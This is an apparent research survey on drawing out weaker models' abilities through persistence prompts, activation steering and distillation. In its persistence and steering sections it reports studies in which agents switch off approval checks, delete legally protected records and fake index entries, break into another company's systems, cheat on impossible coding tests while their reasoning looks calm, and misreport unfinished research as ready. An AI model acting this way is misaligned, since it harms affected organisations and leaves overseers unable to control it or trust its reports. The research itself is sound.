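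Lee and colleagues credit the gain to verification rather than better search because the agents submitted valid solutions much more often. The share of episodes with a valid solution rose by 31% in relative terms, while average quality rose by 24%. If an episode with no valid solution scores zero, the increase in valid solutions is enough to explain the whole gain, even if the valid solutions themselves were no better. This evidence is indirect, and a count of how many of the extra tool calls checked solutions and how many looked for new ones would be more convincing.

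The re-sent message may also have given agents more than encouragement. It was sent only when an agent stopped with the goal unmet, so the agent could take it as a hint that its answer was wrong. That hint would help the agent check its work, and a user without an automatic checker could not provide it. The experiment had no control message to test for this.

The standard harness used as the baseline already includes text such as "Keep working until the task is actually complete", and the amount varies by model family. The added line may have contributed so little partly because the agents already had similar instructions. The researchers also scored as zero 24 episodes that ran out of time when run with the line and re-sends, which makes the measured gain smaller.

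Preventing an agent from stopping early helps much less if the agent loses track of what it has already done. Cai and colleagues tested this on 36 tasks of finding files and other items in code repositories, with three GPT models in two harnesses. Averaged over the six combinations, the agents completed 20% of tasks when they could stop freely and 25% when the harness prevented them from stopping short of the target. They completed 73% when the harness also kept a record of submitted items and moved them on to pages of search results they had not seen. Without that record, 88% of the items that GPT-4.1 mini submitted in one harness were duplicates. On a set of small data-repair jobs, agents completed 0% of tasks whether or not they could stop early, and 25–50% with a record of which jobs remained.

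### The cost in broken rules

To test whether added persistence keeps an agent from stopping when it should, Lee and colleagues wrote three tasks that no agent could finish within the rules. In one, the agent had to bring a store of records below its size limit. Deleting everything the rules allowed still left the store too big, and the remaining records were under a legal hold. The correct response was to stop and report the problem.

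With the completion line and the re-sends, the share of runs that broke a rule rose from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the one commercial model, it rose from 0% to 27.1%. Some agents switched off an approval check that was blocking them. One deleted the protected records and then filled the index with invented entries, so the records still seemed to be there.

An agent could complete these tasks only by breaking a rule, so the extra violations would have raised its score on a persistence benchmark that checked only for completion.

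Some of the rule-breaking is avoidable. In other runs, a scripted user replied to the agent at each checkpoint. When the user asked the agent why it had taken its last action, the three open models broke rules in 41.7% of runs, compared with 68.8% when they worked alone with the same line and re-sends. This questioning did not lower the quality of solutions on the ten NP-hard problems. Expressing trust and telling the agent to carry on made little difference, and the models broke rules in 65.3% of those runs.

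*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test by the same group, ran 12 open models through 97 scenarios in seven invented organisations, for 13,968 runs in total. In one scenario, a research grant has only one of the two signatures it needs before anyone may pay it. Sometimes the user states the rule in the request, and sometimes it appears only in an internal document that the agent has to read. For the runs without persistence, the researchers also removed the harness's own completion text, which gives a cleaner baseline than in the earlier experiment.

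Persistence raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% for rules in documents and from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules that the user stated. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the text of the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used any of the organisation's work tools.

*Unfinished-Bench* also includes the control that the ten-problem experiment lacked. In the control runs, whenever the agent stopped, the harness sent only a notice that the message was automated and did not come from the user. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position, violations did not differ significantly from those without persistence. Agents also did little extra work, making a median of 24 tool calls per run, compared with 22 without persistence and 41 with it. Sending another turn therefore has little effect by itself. But the control runs omitted both the opening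 completion text and the instruction in the re-sends, so they can't show which mattered more.

The timing of the violations gives some idea of how much the opening instructions contribute on their own. The researchers found 439 matched pairs of runs in which the model broke the rule only with persistence. In half of them, the violation came before any re-send, when the agent had read only the opening instructions. Chance probably inflates that share, because each combination of model, task and condition ran only once. The violation rates imply that about 80 pairs went the other way, with a violation only when persistence was absent. If a similar number of the 439 are chance results that came before any re-send, the opening instructions alone account for closer to 40% of the added violations.

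On the ten NP-hard problems, by contrast, the opening line brought only 14% of the gain in quality. The two experiments don't show whether a developer could drop the opening text, keep the re-sends, and get most of the benefit with fewer violations, because neither tried re-sends alone and they used different baselines and mostly different models.

The averages also hide large differences between models. With persistence, GLM 5.3 went from 30 tool calls per run to 65, but the number of runs in which it violated document rules rose only from one in 194 to two. A model can evidently work much longer without breaking many more rules. For gpt-oss-120b, tool calls rose from 14 to 23, and the share of runs with violations rose from 64.9% to 89.7%. The extra work also costs money, since the median run used 934,000 input tokens with persistence and 255,000 without.

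### Persistence from a prompt and persistence from training

In both NAVER experiments, the persistence came from text in the prompt and would disappear if someone deleted that text. A developer can also train persistence into a model's weights, where it affects every run, whatever the prompt. Other instructions may restrain trained persistence, but no user can remove it.

Training can also make a model persist too long. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of a command-line agent trained on example runs of different lengths, labelled from 4K to 16K. The 4K version gave up too easily. The 12K version persisted usefully, and the 16K version was best at recovering from setbacks but spent too long on easy tasks. On one easy task, the 8K version succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and averaged 13 steps per run, while the 16K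 version succeeded in 3 of 8 and averaged 23. Eight attempts are too few to be sure that the success rates differ, but failed runs on another easy task show how continuing too long can lead to failure. In those runs, the 16K agent often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting fault, and broke the program while trying to fix it.

Trained persistence was also a factor in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called one of the models involved a "highly-persistent internal model". Its technical report says that its models rarely gave up on a task, although no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Agents could be more likely to join in the unauthorised activity when their tasks were harder and their reasoning was longer.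 METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar change in a model the company trained for very long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while the new one often kept trying.

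The incident clearly resembles the NAVER results, since both involve persistent agents with tasks they could not finish within the rules. But Lee and colleagues say they don't claim the two kinds of persistence are the same, and *Unfinished-Bench* did not include any models trained for long runs. The incident also had other causes. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that messages between agents had drawn some of them away from their tasks. It is hard to say how much persistence would have contributed without these. OpenAI also reports that its commercial harness and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, so a prompt can restrain at least some of the behavior that training produces.

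To separate the two kinds, a tester can remove every completion instruction, including those in the harness, and run both models. Any remaining difference in when they stop comes from the models themselves. The tester then gives both models the same completion instruction and re-sends. Suppose the older model's score rises from 40 to 48 and the newer one's from 60 to 61. The lead has fallen from 20 points to 13, so about a third of it came from a working habit that a few sentences of prompting can reproduce. If both scores rise equally, the newer model's training has probably given it something other than persistence. None of these studies makes this comparison between an ordinary model and one trained for long runs.

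### Research agents that give up early

Research is a demanding test of persistence because first experiments often fail and researchers can't know in advance how many attempts a question will need. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a clear case of an agent giving up early. The agent, which used Qwen3.7-Max, wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and ready for its next instruction, and ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had run no experiments and scored zero. A single message telling it to continue might have changed the result.

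*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes less obvious failures to keep working, seen in an automated research system run in more than ten scientific fields. After one negative result, the system would conclude that an idea was hopeless, although a bug in the code was more likely. At other times it waited all night for a human decision that it did not need. It also declared projects ready to write up while the key experiments were unfinished, which looks like progress to anyone who reads only the status updates. The paper gives no counts of these failures and is inconsistent about how serious early abandonment is. Its list of failures describes early abandonment as visible and fixable with a second agent as critic, but its summary puts it among the failures that no agent can see and no current design can fix.

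In a more controlled study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with a much larger budget of six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results and rejected both. Each run ended with less than half the money spent and hours left, although the instructions encouraged the agent to use its remaining budget. The agent had evidence that its work was not good enough, because dozens of rounds of AI review had never recommended acceptance, but it mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar problems.

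In this case, encouragement in the prompt didn't produce persistence. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to poor judgment, such as not recognising dead ends or not knowing what publishable work requires. If they are right, more time would have produced more caveats. They did not force either run to continue, so nobody knows what using the rest of the budget would have achieved.

*PaperBench* (2025), an earlier test in which agents try to reproduce published AI research, did include forced continuation. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to end early and told it to work piece by piece, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored much higher, and o1 overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suspected that the new prompt suited OpenAI's models, and thought Claude might have stayed ahead if they had blocked early stops without changing the prompt.

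### Is persistence itself a capability?

One view is that a model can do a task only if it finishes the task. If a company gives an agent a week of work and gets back a broken product, the failure costs the company the same whatever caused it. On this view, an agent that needs six reminders is less able to work alone than one that needs none. Sun and colleagues lean this way. They describe early abandonment as a lack of motivation, but they also call it a capability problem that needs better models.

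The opposing view is that a sentence in a prompt cannot create skill. Typing "keep going" does not change the weights, so the model must already have been capable of whatever it then achieves. Cai and colleagues say of their own harness that refusing to let an agent stop does not make it better at editing code or recognising the right items. The levelling off after four re-sends also fits this view, since the re-sends appear to have brought out what the three models could do and then stopped helping.

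Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the model. Persistence is as useful as any other strength to someone buying a whole product, but someone comparing base models would count a gain from a few reminders as only elicitation.

The harder problem is that deciding to stop takes skill. An agent has to know whether its work is correct, what remains to be done and whether there is another approach to try. The agents in *DeployBench* stopped because their checks were too weak, and many of those in *BABA-Bench* stopped because they had not found a way forward. Knowing when to give up is also difficult. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, agents chose correctly 84% of the time when they should have continued, but chose wrongly in 201 of the 272 verified cases where they should have stopped or changed course. An agent that never stopped would score very well on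 the cases where continuing was right.

One way to separate willingness from skill is to give an agent a plain instruction to continue in some runs, and in others the information it lacks, such as a workable plan or a list of what remains. An agent that succeeds with the instruction alone had the skill but stopped too soon, while one that needs the information was missing an ability. By that test, agents struggled with the item-finding tasks of Cai and colleagues mostly because they didn't keep track of their progress, since refusing early stops added 5 points and a record of progress added another 47. On the ten NP-hard problems, the main trouble seems to have been stopping too soon, although this is less certain because each re-send may have contained a hint.

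## Steering the weaker model's internal activations

Reminding a model to keep going works only if the model responds to the reminder. Activation steering instead changes the numbers inside the network while it runs, without relying on the wording of a prompt. If a weaker model then does something it seldom did before, it probably already had the ability and the usual prompts failed to bring it out. Steering requires direct access to the network, so outsiders can steer open-weight models, but only the developers can steer Claude or GPT.

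### How to make a steering vector

At each layer of a language model, the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. To make a steering vector, researchers collect some text in which the model shows a behaviour and some in which it doesn't. They run both through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

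If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0). Real activations have thousands of numbers. While the model writes its answer, the researchers add the vector at the chosen layer, multiplied by a strength α:

new activation = old activation + α × v

A positive α encourages the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, made vectors for behaviours such as backtracking, where a model abandons its approach and tries another. They used three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from its much larger reasoning model, R1. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in 500 reasoning traces. The researchers estimated how much each vector would change the model's next token at each layer and picked a layer where the effect was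 large, ignoring the earliest layers, which mostly reflect individual words. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

The vector was the same for every task, so it could not have contained the steps of any particular solution. The rest of the network had to turn a general push towards backtracking into a new approach to each problem. Successful steering therefore suggests that the model already has the mechanisms for a behaviour. In this experiment, though, DeepSeek had trained the models on traces full of backtracking. To find out what such training adds, researchers have to steer a base model that hasn't had it.

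### Giving a base model a reasoning model's timing

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered the weaker model's internal activations in nine pairs, each a base model and a reasoning model that a developer had made from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with RL, four were distilled from R1, and one, QwQ-32B, was trained with SFT followed by RL.

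The researchers first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into a few recurring patterns. A language model then named each pattern after reading sample sentences. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder from different random starting points, about 93% of the patterns matched.

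Next, they trained a steering vector for each category. They fed the reasoning model's traces to the base model and found every position where the two models would have produced different tokens. They then adjusted the vectors, along with a small network that sets their strength, until adding the right vector made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. This method uses more information than a simple difference of averages.

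Finally, they ran both models together as a hybrid on new maths problems. Both models predict the next token, and if they agree, the hybrid uses that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder assigns the reasoning model's activations to a category. The hybrid then adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model generates the token.

Three of the pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare. These are their results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems:

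| Reasoning model | Training | Base score | Hybrid score | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 23% |

For the RL-trained model, the gap recovered is

(81.8 − 61.1) / (95.8 − 61.1) = 20.7 / 34.7, or about 60%

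Across three maths benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for the RL-trained models, while steering roughly 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11% for the distilled models, but that average includes QwQ-32B. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5%, and the two smallest gained almost nothing.

The 76% figure also makes the larger models' results look better than they are. Some of the highest shares of the gap recovered come from the smallest pair, where the reasoning model scored only about 9 points above its base on MATH500. For the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter RL models, the hybrid recovered about half the gap on the two harder benchmarks and around 90% on GSM8K, which has simpler word problems.

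Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly taught these models when to use behaviours the base model already had, while distillation also taught new ones. Researchers still dispute how far that holds for RL in general.

### What the hybrid borrows from the stronger model

The main objection to this experiment is that the hybrid consults the reasoning model at every token, so the base model isn't working alone. It is like a student sitting an exam beside a tutor who taps the desk whenever the student is about to write something the tutor wouldn't, then holds up a card with "check that" or "try another way". The student writes every word, but a good mark wouldn't show that the student could pass without the tutor.

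Venhoff and colleagues reply that a handful of vectors, applied to a small share of tokens, carry too little information to dictate correct answers. But a choice among 15 categories carries up to about 4 bits, so 50 interventions could carry about 200 bits, far more than the roughly 10 needed to specify an answer between 0 and 1,000.

Their control experiments are better evidence. They repeated the test on two RL pairs, each time spoiling one part of the method:

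| Version of the hybrid | Gap recovered, 1.5B model | Gap recovered, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | about 77% | about 77% |
| Random token positions | −8% | 28% |
| Random directions in place of the trained vectors | −28% | −13% |

Steering with a randomly chosen category at the right positions recovered 20–28%. Choosing the right positions therefore helps a little by itself, but most of the gain depends on using the right vector.

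The distilled pairs also help to answer the objection, suggesting that having a strong model in the loop is not enough. R1-Distill-32B was as strong a tutor as the RL-trained model and intervened almost twice as often, yet its hybrid recovered only a quarter as much of the gap. The researchers acknowledge that they may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models, in which case the low figure would reflect their method rather than what distillation teaches.

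The 32-billion-parameter base model can write out solutions to many problems that it normally fails, provided something else tells it when to change course. This doesn't show whether the model could easily learn that timing itself. Backtracking at the right moment requires noticing that something has gone wrong, which may be the hardest part. The base model and the hybrid also had identical prompts, and none of the controls tried a better one, so a better prompt might have recovered some of the gap without steering.

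### Changing thirteen numbers

One way to remove the tutor is to make a tiny permanent change to the weaker model and let it work alone. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small that change can be. The usual cheap method of retraining, called LoRA, freezes each of the model's weight matrices W and trains a small correction to it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, even its smallest setting trains about 3 million numbers. Morris and colleagues shrank the correction much further:

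W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions. Each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only a few numbers, v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way with RL on maths problems and compared it with ordinary RL on all its weights.

| Numbers trained | Average score on six maths benchmarks | Share of the full gain |
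|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, about the same as 26 letters of text, and that is hardly enough to teach a model new mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that the model already had the knowledge and only needed a different style, such as writing longer answers. If so, much of the gain from RL here was elicitation.

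On GSM8K, training just 13 parameters took the model to 91% with RL but only 83% with SFT. The researchers' explanation is that SFT makes a model copy every detail of the example answers, relevant or not, while RL gives it only a score for each attempt, so it has far less to store. This explanation also fits the difference between RL and distillation in the hybrid experiments, although the methods have little in common.

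This work's best-known result, 91% on GSM8K after training 13 parameters, is less impressive given how well the model scored before training. The paper's text puts that earlier score at 76%, but its results table puts it at 88.2%, so the gain is either 15 points or less than 4. The averages in the table above are a better guide to the gains, though the first and last rows come from another team's runs.

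Finding a small change can still take a lot of training. The GSM8K training used about 90,000 attempts to find its 13 numbers, with three passes through 7,500 problems and four attempts at each. The starting model had also been through post-training, so the result is weaker evidence about base models than the hybrid is. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in maths.

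### Looking like a reasoning model

It is easier to make a model behave like a stronger one than to make it succeed like one. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models from the same families. GPT-4o labelled nine behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 models. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated how much more often answers were correct when it was present:

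lift = P(correct, given the behaviour) − P(correct, given no such behaviour)

Reasoning models showed three behaviours much more often than the other models: self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressing uncertainty. In traces from text-only models, self-correction had a lift of 12 points, hypothesis testing had 1, and expressing uncertainty had −14. Confidence that matched the quality of the reasoning was one of the strongest signs of a correct answer, with a lift of 80 points, but reasoning models showed it no more often than the others.

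That 80 is probably inflated, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while it labelled the traces, and a judge who knows an answer is wrong will easily decide the model was overconfident. Lift is also only a correlation. Models may express doubt more often on hard problems, which they would get wrong anyway.

To control for problem difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 problems and compared traces of the same problem. In this comparison, expressing uncertainty made almost no difference to the reasoning model's accuracy. Self-correction was associated with a 27-point rise in accuracy for the reasoning model but only an 8-point rise for the ordinary one. That would make sense if reasoning models had learned when to correct themselves, as Venhoff and colleagues argue, and not just to do it more often.

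A tester who steers a weaker model towards more backtracking should measure its score as well as its behaviour, because a trace with more backtracking can look like better reasoning and still end in the same wrong answer.

### Steering compared with prompting

Steering isn't worth the effort if a prompt can produce the same change. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the intended behaviour.

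| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on general dispositions but did much worse on roles that need specific knowledge. Steering along one direction can make a model more outgoing, but it can't supply the details of Marie Curie's life. When comparing two models, steering is therefore a reasonable way to test whether the weaker one lacks a disposition, but a poor way to test for missing knowledge.

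Steering also made the answers less coherent and less relevant to the question. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 and relevance 44, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting. Both fell steadily as steering strength rose, while the intended trait peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, so choosing the strength carefully would probably do less harm. Bas and Novak steered only one model at one layer, and other layers might have worked better for the behaviours that failed.

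A steering vector that works on average can still have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions about assistant behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual examples used to make the vector pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less. Braun argues that steering is unreliable for some behaviours because a single straight direction is too simple to capture them.

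A failed steering experiment is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or the behaviour may not correspond to a single direction. Success is much stronger evidence that the model has the ability, provided that a random vector of the same size doesn't work equally well.

### From chat to agent tasks

Researchers usually tune steering vectors on single questions in a chat, but many of the score gaps that matter are between agents. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured how well vectors that change how often a model refuses requests carry over from chat to agents. Pinto tried many strengths in both settings and found the strength at which each vector had half its full effect.

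The vectors still worked in agent tasks, but often at a different strength. Qwen2.5-7B needed about 33 units to reach half the effect in chat and 21 as an agent. Llama-3.1-8B needed more as an agent (5.9) than in chat (4.8), although that difference was no longer clear under a stricter analysis. Qwen2.5-3B needed nearly the same strength in both settings.

Testing a steering vector at a single strength is very misleading. For the Llama model, the effect in agent tasks ranged from about a fifteenth of the effect in chat to slightly more than the effect in chat, depending on the strength. In all five cases that Pinto checked, the effect looked stronger in agent tasks than in chat at one strength and weaker at another. A tester who moves a vector from chat to an agent needs to test the whole range of strengths again before deciding that the vector has failed.

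### Effort, giving up and shortcuts

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested steering vectors for persistence and four other traits in 1,800 short agent runs with Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The persistence vector failed, although persistence ought to be a good target for steering because it is a disposition and needs no new facts. At low strength the vector had no statistically significant effect, and at higher strengths it only made the agent do less.

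The autonomy vector worked much better. Without steering, the agent asked the user for help an average of 1.04 times per task and used its other tools 0.30 times. With steering, it asked 0.12 times and used its other tools 2.10 times, so requests for help fell from 78% of its tool calls to about 5%. Handing the task back to the user is one of the main ways that agents stop early, so the autonomy vector may have changed part of what a user would call persistence. Yap found that all five vectors mostly affected the same tendency, which was whether the agent acted independently or deferred to the user.

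The experiment was a poor test of long-term effort because Yap measured persistence by counting turns and capped every run at five. Yap also used prepared tool responses and measured what the agent did, not whether it completed the task, so the results can't show that more autonomy would raise a benchmark score. A proper test would let the steered agents run for hours and count the tasks they solve.

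Others have steered narrower kinds of effort. *The Halt Vector* (2026) uses a vector that changes how long a reasoning model thinks before it answers. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes an earlier method that steers "lazy" agents into using a tool when the task calls for one.

The clearest evidence on shortcuts comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then made a vector for each emotion from the model's activations. They gave the model coding tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. Adding that vector made the model cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less. Anthropic says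 none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

With the "desperate" vector added, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so reading that reasoning would not have revealed that the vector was the cause.

The same vector became active when Sonnet 4.5 was using up its token budget during a long coding session. This might help explain why Cognition saw the model take shortcuts as it neared the apparent end of its context window, but the steering experiments on cheating used impossible tasks and did not test this connection. Anthropic also found that the emotion vectors came from pretraining, while post-training changed how strongly they activated. Two models built on the same base could therefore be equally capable but differ in how readily they cut corners.

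## Fine-tuning a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs

A steering vector can only draw out abilities a model already has. Fine-tuning the weaker model (the student) on text from the stronger one (the teacher) takes more compute, but it can also add facts and methods. If the student catches up, that shows the teacher's lead on the tasks tested did not require a better base model. It doesn't show that the student had the ability before fine-tuning, because it may have learned something new.

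How closely a student model matches its teacher depends largely on what the teacher supplies. Training on broad collections of final answers mainly taught early students to imitate their teacher's style. Training on full reasoning traces has produced large gains in maths. Summaries of the reasoning also help, though researchers disagree about how much is lost in summarising. The method that has produced large gains with the least compute is to have the student generate its own attempts and the teacher score every token.

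### Learning from final answers

SFT on a teacher's text minimises a simple loss. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's answer up to that point. A token with p = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6. The same rule applies to every token, whether it is part of a friendly opening or the key fact. Much of a chat answer is phrasing and layout, so a student can lower its loss a lot by copying the teacher's style.

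In 2023 many people expected this method to let small open models catch up with ChatGPT. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and consisted mostly of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

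About 70 crowd workers compared the best student's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which, and rated around 70% of the student's answers as equal or better. But on tests of exam knowledge, programming and factual recall, the students did no better than their own base models and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more training data did not. In one example, the student answered a question about reinforcement learning algorithms in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

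GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers', so replacing the workers with an automatic judge would not have exposed the problem.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues trained a student on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, and the student's accuracy on that benchmark came close to ChatGPT's. Six thousand examples can cover only a small part of the facts in such a benchmark, so the student probably knew many of the answers already and learned to give them in the short form the benchmark marks as correct. If so, much of the gain was elicitation.

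Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models rather than more imitation. Their evidence supports this for chat data amounting, by their estimate, to about a thousandth of the pretraining data. They did not train on long reasoning traces, because ChatGPT did not produce any.

### Combining one model's pretraining with another's fine-tuning

A second study from 2023 reached a similar view of base models without training anything. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, treated fine-tuning as a change in token probabilities that they could measure in one model and apply to another. To imitate a large model with a small model's fine-tuning, they calculated

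p(token) ∝ p_large base × (p_small tuned / p_small base)

and rescaled the results so that they added up to 1. The ratio in brackets represents what fine-tuning changed. The first term represents what the large model learned in pretraining.

Their example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With invented probabilities for three possible next words, the calculation looks like this:

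| Next word | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio | Large base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Paris | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| A wrong city | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The small tuned model responds to the user's question with a place but can't identify the right one. The large base model can identify the right place but is more likely to give the year. Combined, they answer correctly.

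Mitchell and colleagues combined a base model of one size with the fine-tuning of another in three model families, pairing 7-billion-parameter versions with versions of up to 180 billion. They set the small tuned model's score at 0 and the large tuned model's at 1, so each result is a share of the gap between them. A large base model with small-model fine-tuning recovered nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy, while a small base model with large-model fine-tuning gained mostly in helpfulness. These results suggest that factual knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly determines how well a model does what the user wants.

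The helpfulness result is the weaker of the two because GPT-4 judged it by estimating how likely a critical user was to be satisfied, and that kind of impression misled GPT-4 about the imitation models. "Large-model fine-tuning" means the change that fine-tuning made in a large network, not a larger amount of fine-tuning, and that change may draw on knowledge already in the large network. The prompts were everyday chat and requests for explanations, so the experiment has little bearing on long reasoning or agent work.

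### Learning from full reasoning traces

In early 2025, DeepSeek showed that student models could gain far more when the training text included the teacher's reasoning. It trained small Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples from its R1 model. Thinking Machines reports that the resulting 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 55.5% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students, and the 14-billion-parameter one scored 69.7%.

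These students seem to have learned something new from the traces, since Venhoff and colleagues recovered only 11% of the gap on average by steering the base models.

The change since 2023 can't be credited entirely to the traces, because other things changed too. The newer base models were better at maths before any distillation. There was also more data, since even at 1,000 tokens each, 800,000 examples would come to more than five times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. The newer students were mostly tested on maths, which was close to what they had trained on, and imitation had already worked on such tasks in 2023.

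Training on more traces continues to help, but at a falling rate. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with reasoning from QwQ-32B, and the model scored 60% on AIME'24. The company estimated from the trend that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts. That is roughly 4 points for each doubling of the data, so reaching 80% would take about 10 million prompts, if the trend held that far.

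A more controlled experiment removed the working from the teacher's maths answers while keeping the teacher, student and prompts the same. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, used Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, with 10,000 prompts in maths, coding and general instructions. The teacher's long reasoning mode was off, so the working was the ordinary step-by-step explanation in its answers. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 when the training data included that working. When Jiang cut each maths answer down to the result, the student scored 31.4%, but its coding score did not fall.

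The difference between maths and code makes sense because a maths answer such as "42" contains none of the steps that led to it, while a finished program contains most of its own logic. Jiang removed only the explanation around the code. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal from a teacher model's code without any reasoning trace.

The 36-point fall probably overstates how much maths the student learned from the written-out working. The student was already instruction-tuned and could write out solutions, and training on bare results would have taught it to skip steps it needed. Two of Jiang's other experiments also suggest that the student was not learning much new maths. In one, another model reworded the teacher's answers as freely as it could while keeping them correct, and the student scored 69.4%, slightly above normal. In the other, up to 30% of the training answers were deliberately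 wrong, but the student's maths and coding scores stayed within about 3% of normal, so the examples were probably reminding it how to lay out a solution.

### Summaries, imperfect traces and later RL

Many companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so it matters how much a student model can learn from a summary. OpenAI tested this on coding and defensive security work. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that after SFT and a light round of RL, students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on high-level summaries. O'Shei gives no figures for the difference. The finding comes from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026 to explain why the company hides its models' full traces.

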